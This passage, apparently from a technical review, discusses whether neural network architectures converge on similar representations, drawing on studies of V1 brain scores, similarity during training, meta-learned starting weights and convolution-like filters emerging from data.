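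High scores for untrained networks can also come from the analysis. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) revisits his earlier result that an untrained convolutional network matched V1 better than a trained one. He used two collections of human brain scans and two methods, regression and the representational similarity analysis that Hermann and Lampinen used.

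With regression, the trained network was ahead in both collections. The untrained network led mainly when the similarity analysis did not remove a response pattern common to all images. The comparison then mostly reflected how strongly each image activated V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. In one collection, the untrained network led by 0.116 in this analysis, but removing the differences in overall strength put the trained network ahead by 0.009.

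Gokce and Schrimpf used regression, so this problem doesn't apply to their results. But Leutenegger also found that a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any network did. The same baseline would show how much of the ResNets' head start goes beyond brightness and contrast.

### Comparing networks with one another during training

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested the prior hypothesis more directly by comparing two ResNets and two VGG networks with one another as they learned. They rotated one network's activations to fit another's as closely as possible, then measured the correlation between them. Almost all of the eventual similarity appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked.

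Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the similarity comes mainly from the input images, architectural biases and early training dynamics, rather than from the final solution to the task. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the images from that of architecture, because the networks in each comparison saw the same images and were all convolutional. The first pass also already involves a lot of training, since on ImageNet it covers about 1.3 million photographs, and they took no measurements partway through.

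Similarity between the networks levelled off quickly, and the differences that remained after the first pass mostly persisted. If architecture worked like the prior in the table, similarity should have kept rising for as long as the data provided more evidence. However, the measure may not detect later changes, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. In the earliest layers, the networks were already similar before training, and training sometimes made them slightly less similar.

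They also found a difference between architectures that training did not remove. They matched the individual units of two networks that differed only in their random seed, then randomly rotated one network's activations and matched the units again. For convolutional networks, the rotation usually lowered the match scores. In ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the highest score of any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58. For vision transformers, rotation made no noticeable difference.

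Individual units therefore partly correspond across convolutional networks, but not across vision transformers. This fits the earlier point that the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special status. Two vision transformers can still learn the same features and represent them along different directions. The test of the transformers also covered only the class token.

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, followed convolutional networks and vision transformers through training on the same photographs. They measured how similar the final layer's weight vectors were to each other, with one vector for each class. In both families, the vectors of the most similar classes moved closer together, then moved apart and finally settled.

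The first phase peaked after about 15 passes through the data in the convolutional networks and about 40 in the transformers. The transformers may have been slower partly because they were trained with CutMix and the convolutional networks were not. Some differences also remained in how the average similarity between classes changed over training.

For language models, the evidence concerns predictions, not features. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds for each architecture. From step 80 of 4,000 (about 42 million tokens) onward, any two models' log-probabilities for words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

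Here architecture had no large early effect that slowly faded, at least after the first 80 steps. This fits the early agreement between Pythia's local neighbourhoods and those of the fully trained Mamba. But the correlation may mostly reflect simple regularities. How common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words and how similar it is to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The models could match on all three and still differ in features that matter for only a few words.

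Michaelov and colleagues released 73 copies of each model, saved during training. Researchers could train SAEs on these copies to see whether feature overlap between Pythia and Mamba grows or shrinks with more training. Comparing the six Mamba seeds would also provide the seed baseline that Wang and colleagues lacked.

### Replacing the starting weights

A network's bias comes from its starting weights as well as its architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, separated the two with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that make new tasks easy to learn. If $\theta$ are the starting weights, one step of learning on a task gives

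$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets a separate step size for each weight. Meta-learning adjusts $\theta$ and $\alpha$ over thousands of tasks so that $\theta'$ does well on new examples of each task. In Bayesian terms, the network learns a prior from related problems.

The 430 meta-trained models were multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. In concept learning, the models had to infer a rule such as "red and square" from a few labelled objects. In modular arithmetic, they had to use noisy samples to infer a function, such as the remainder after division by 12. In Omniglot, they had to recognise 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each.

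The table gives the range from the lowest to the highest average across architectures. In the first three rows, the range also covers two input formats, images and bit strings. Networks with random starting weights took 200 training steps on concepts and Omniglot and 10 on arithmetic, where they soon began to overfit. Meta-trained networks took one.

| Task | Random start | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|
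| Concepts, 10 examples (accuracy) | 77.5–85.9% | 93.5–94.7% |
| Arithmetic, odd divisors to even ones (error) | 5.3–35.4 | 0.9–2.5 |
| Arithmetic, divisors up to 20 to larger ones (error) | 45.8–60.1 | 60.4–99.4 |
| Omniglot (accuracy) | 8.3–73.6% | 26.0–94.9% |

In concept learning, the differences between architectures almost disappeared. They also shrank greatly in arithmetic when the new divisors lay between familiar ones, although the largest error was still nearly three times the smallest.

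On Omniglot, the overall range across architectures hardly changed because the LSTM improved only from 8.3% to 26.0%. But the transformer rose from 11.9% to 89.6%, close to the convolutional network's 94.9%. Architecture mattered more when the training tasks were narrow. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained only on ancient alphabets, the transformer reached 55.4%, while the convolutional network still reached 89.8%.

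A learned prior can also be wrong. When the new divisors were larger than any in meta-training, every architecture did worse with its meta-learned initialization than with a random one. The LSTM that received bits had the smallest error on familiar divisors and the largest on the larger ones. An LSTM that received images kept fitting patterns that resembled the familiar divisors, even when the samples clearly showed a different pattern.

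Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights. However, the meta-learned starting weights came from training on many related tasks, so the experiment shows that earlier training can make up for a less suitable architecture. The researchers also measured accuracy in small networks, and two architectures can be equally accurate but learn different features.

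### How data can produce convolution-like filters

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, examined the features learned by a fully connected network with one hidden layer, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel. This design doesn't favour nearby pixels or apply the same filter in different places, yet the network developed filters much like those of a convolutional network.

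The network had to distinguish two kinds of synthetic image that differ in how quickly brightness varies across them. Both kinds are translation-invariant, which means that any pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere. To make an image, Ingrosso and Goldt started from smooth Gaussian noise $z$ and transformed each pixel:

$$x = \frac{\psi(g z)}{Z(g)}$$

The S-shaped function $\psi$ flattens at high and low values, and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When $g$ is small, $\psi$ is almost a straight line and the image stays blurry. A large $g$ pushes most pixels towards one of two extremes, which creates patches with sharp edges.

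After training, about half of the 100 hidden units had large weights only in one small part of the image. The others had wave-like weights that extended across all of it. To measure how concentrated a unit's weights $w_i$ are, Ingrosso and Goldt used

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

If a unit spreads its weight equally over $k$ pixels and puts none on the rest, this quantity equals $1/k$. It is about 0.001 for a unit that covers a whole 28-by-28 image and 0.11 for one that covers a three-by-three patch.

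They then made a control set of Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The network learned this task almost as well, but none of its units became localised. Translation invariance and pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to produce localised units. The images also need structure that appears only across three or more pixels, such as sharp edges.

A simplified model with a single unit shows why. Leaving out the average over the two kinds of image, its weights change during training as

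$$\dot{w} = a\, C w + b\, \Delta T(w, w, w)$$

where $C$ contains the correlations between pairs of pixels and $a$ and $b$ are coefficients. $\Delta T$, the fourth-order cumulant, contains whatever correlation among four pixels the pairs don't account for.

For Gaussian images, $\Delta T$ is zero, so only the first term remains. Translation invariance means the entries of $C$ depend only on the distance between two pixels. Its eigenvectors are therefore waves, for the same reason that the months form a circle, and the weights converge to a few waves that extend across the whole image.

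For images with sharp edges, $\Delta T$ is not zero. Ingrosso and Goldt broke it down into its strongest patterns and found that these become more localised as $g$ increases, and that the unit's weights become localised in the same way. When they left the second term out of the calculation, the weights stayed spread out at every value of $g$.

With enough hidden units, the localised filters covered the whole image and closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. But the fully connected network had to learn a separate copy of the filter for each position in the image.

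Learning these copies took a lot of data. The experiment that showed the filters covering a two-dimensional image used 40 million training images of only 400 pixels each. The filters also became localised late in training. At first, the network's error was the same as if it had trained on the Gaussian images, and the two errors diverged only when the localised filters began to form.

This is a clear case of data producing a structure that convolutional networks have built in, but it doesn't show that the same happens with real photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks don't develop convolutional filters when they learn ordinary image classification, unless researchers prune weights or add special regularisation. They cite d'Ascoli and colleagues, who found that gradient descent from random weights doesn't reach the convolutional solution, even though a wide enough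 network could represent it.

### When architecture should matter most

If architecture acts as a prior, it should matter most when evidence is scarce. In the example at the start, the second architecture needs about 46 examples to move the odds on $F$ from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. If only one example in a thousand helps to distinguish $F$ from $G$, it needs about 46,000. A dataset can therefore be large enough to outweigh the prior for common features but too small to do so for rare ones. Averaging over many features could then hide the remaining differences between architectures in the rare ones.

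Short training has much the same effect as little data, because the network hasn't yet used the evidence in the data. How much training is enough depends on the objective as well as the architecture, as the slow progress of ViT-S trained with labels suggests.

More of the same data may not fix poor optimisation, but a better optimiser, residual connections or better starting weights might. If the architecture can't represent a feature at all, as BagNets can't represent the overall shape of an object, only a change of architecture will help.

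To test which explanation applies to the LSTM that didn't learn the last-digit feature of numbers, one could train it for much longer on the same text. If it then learned the feature, it had only lacked evidence or time. If it still failed, one could copy the transformer's number vectors into its embedding table and continue training. If the LSTM kept the feature and used it to make better predictions, the architecture would be able to represent it, but gradient descent would have difficulty finding it.
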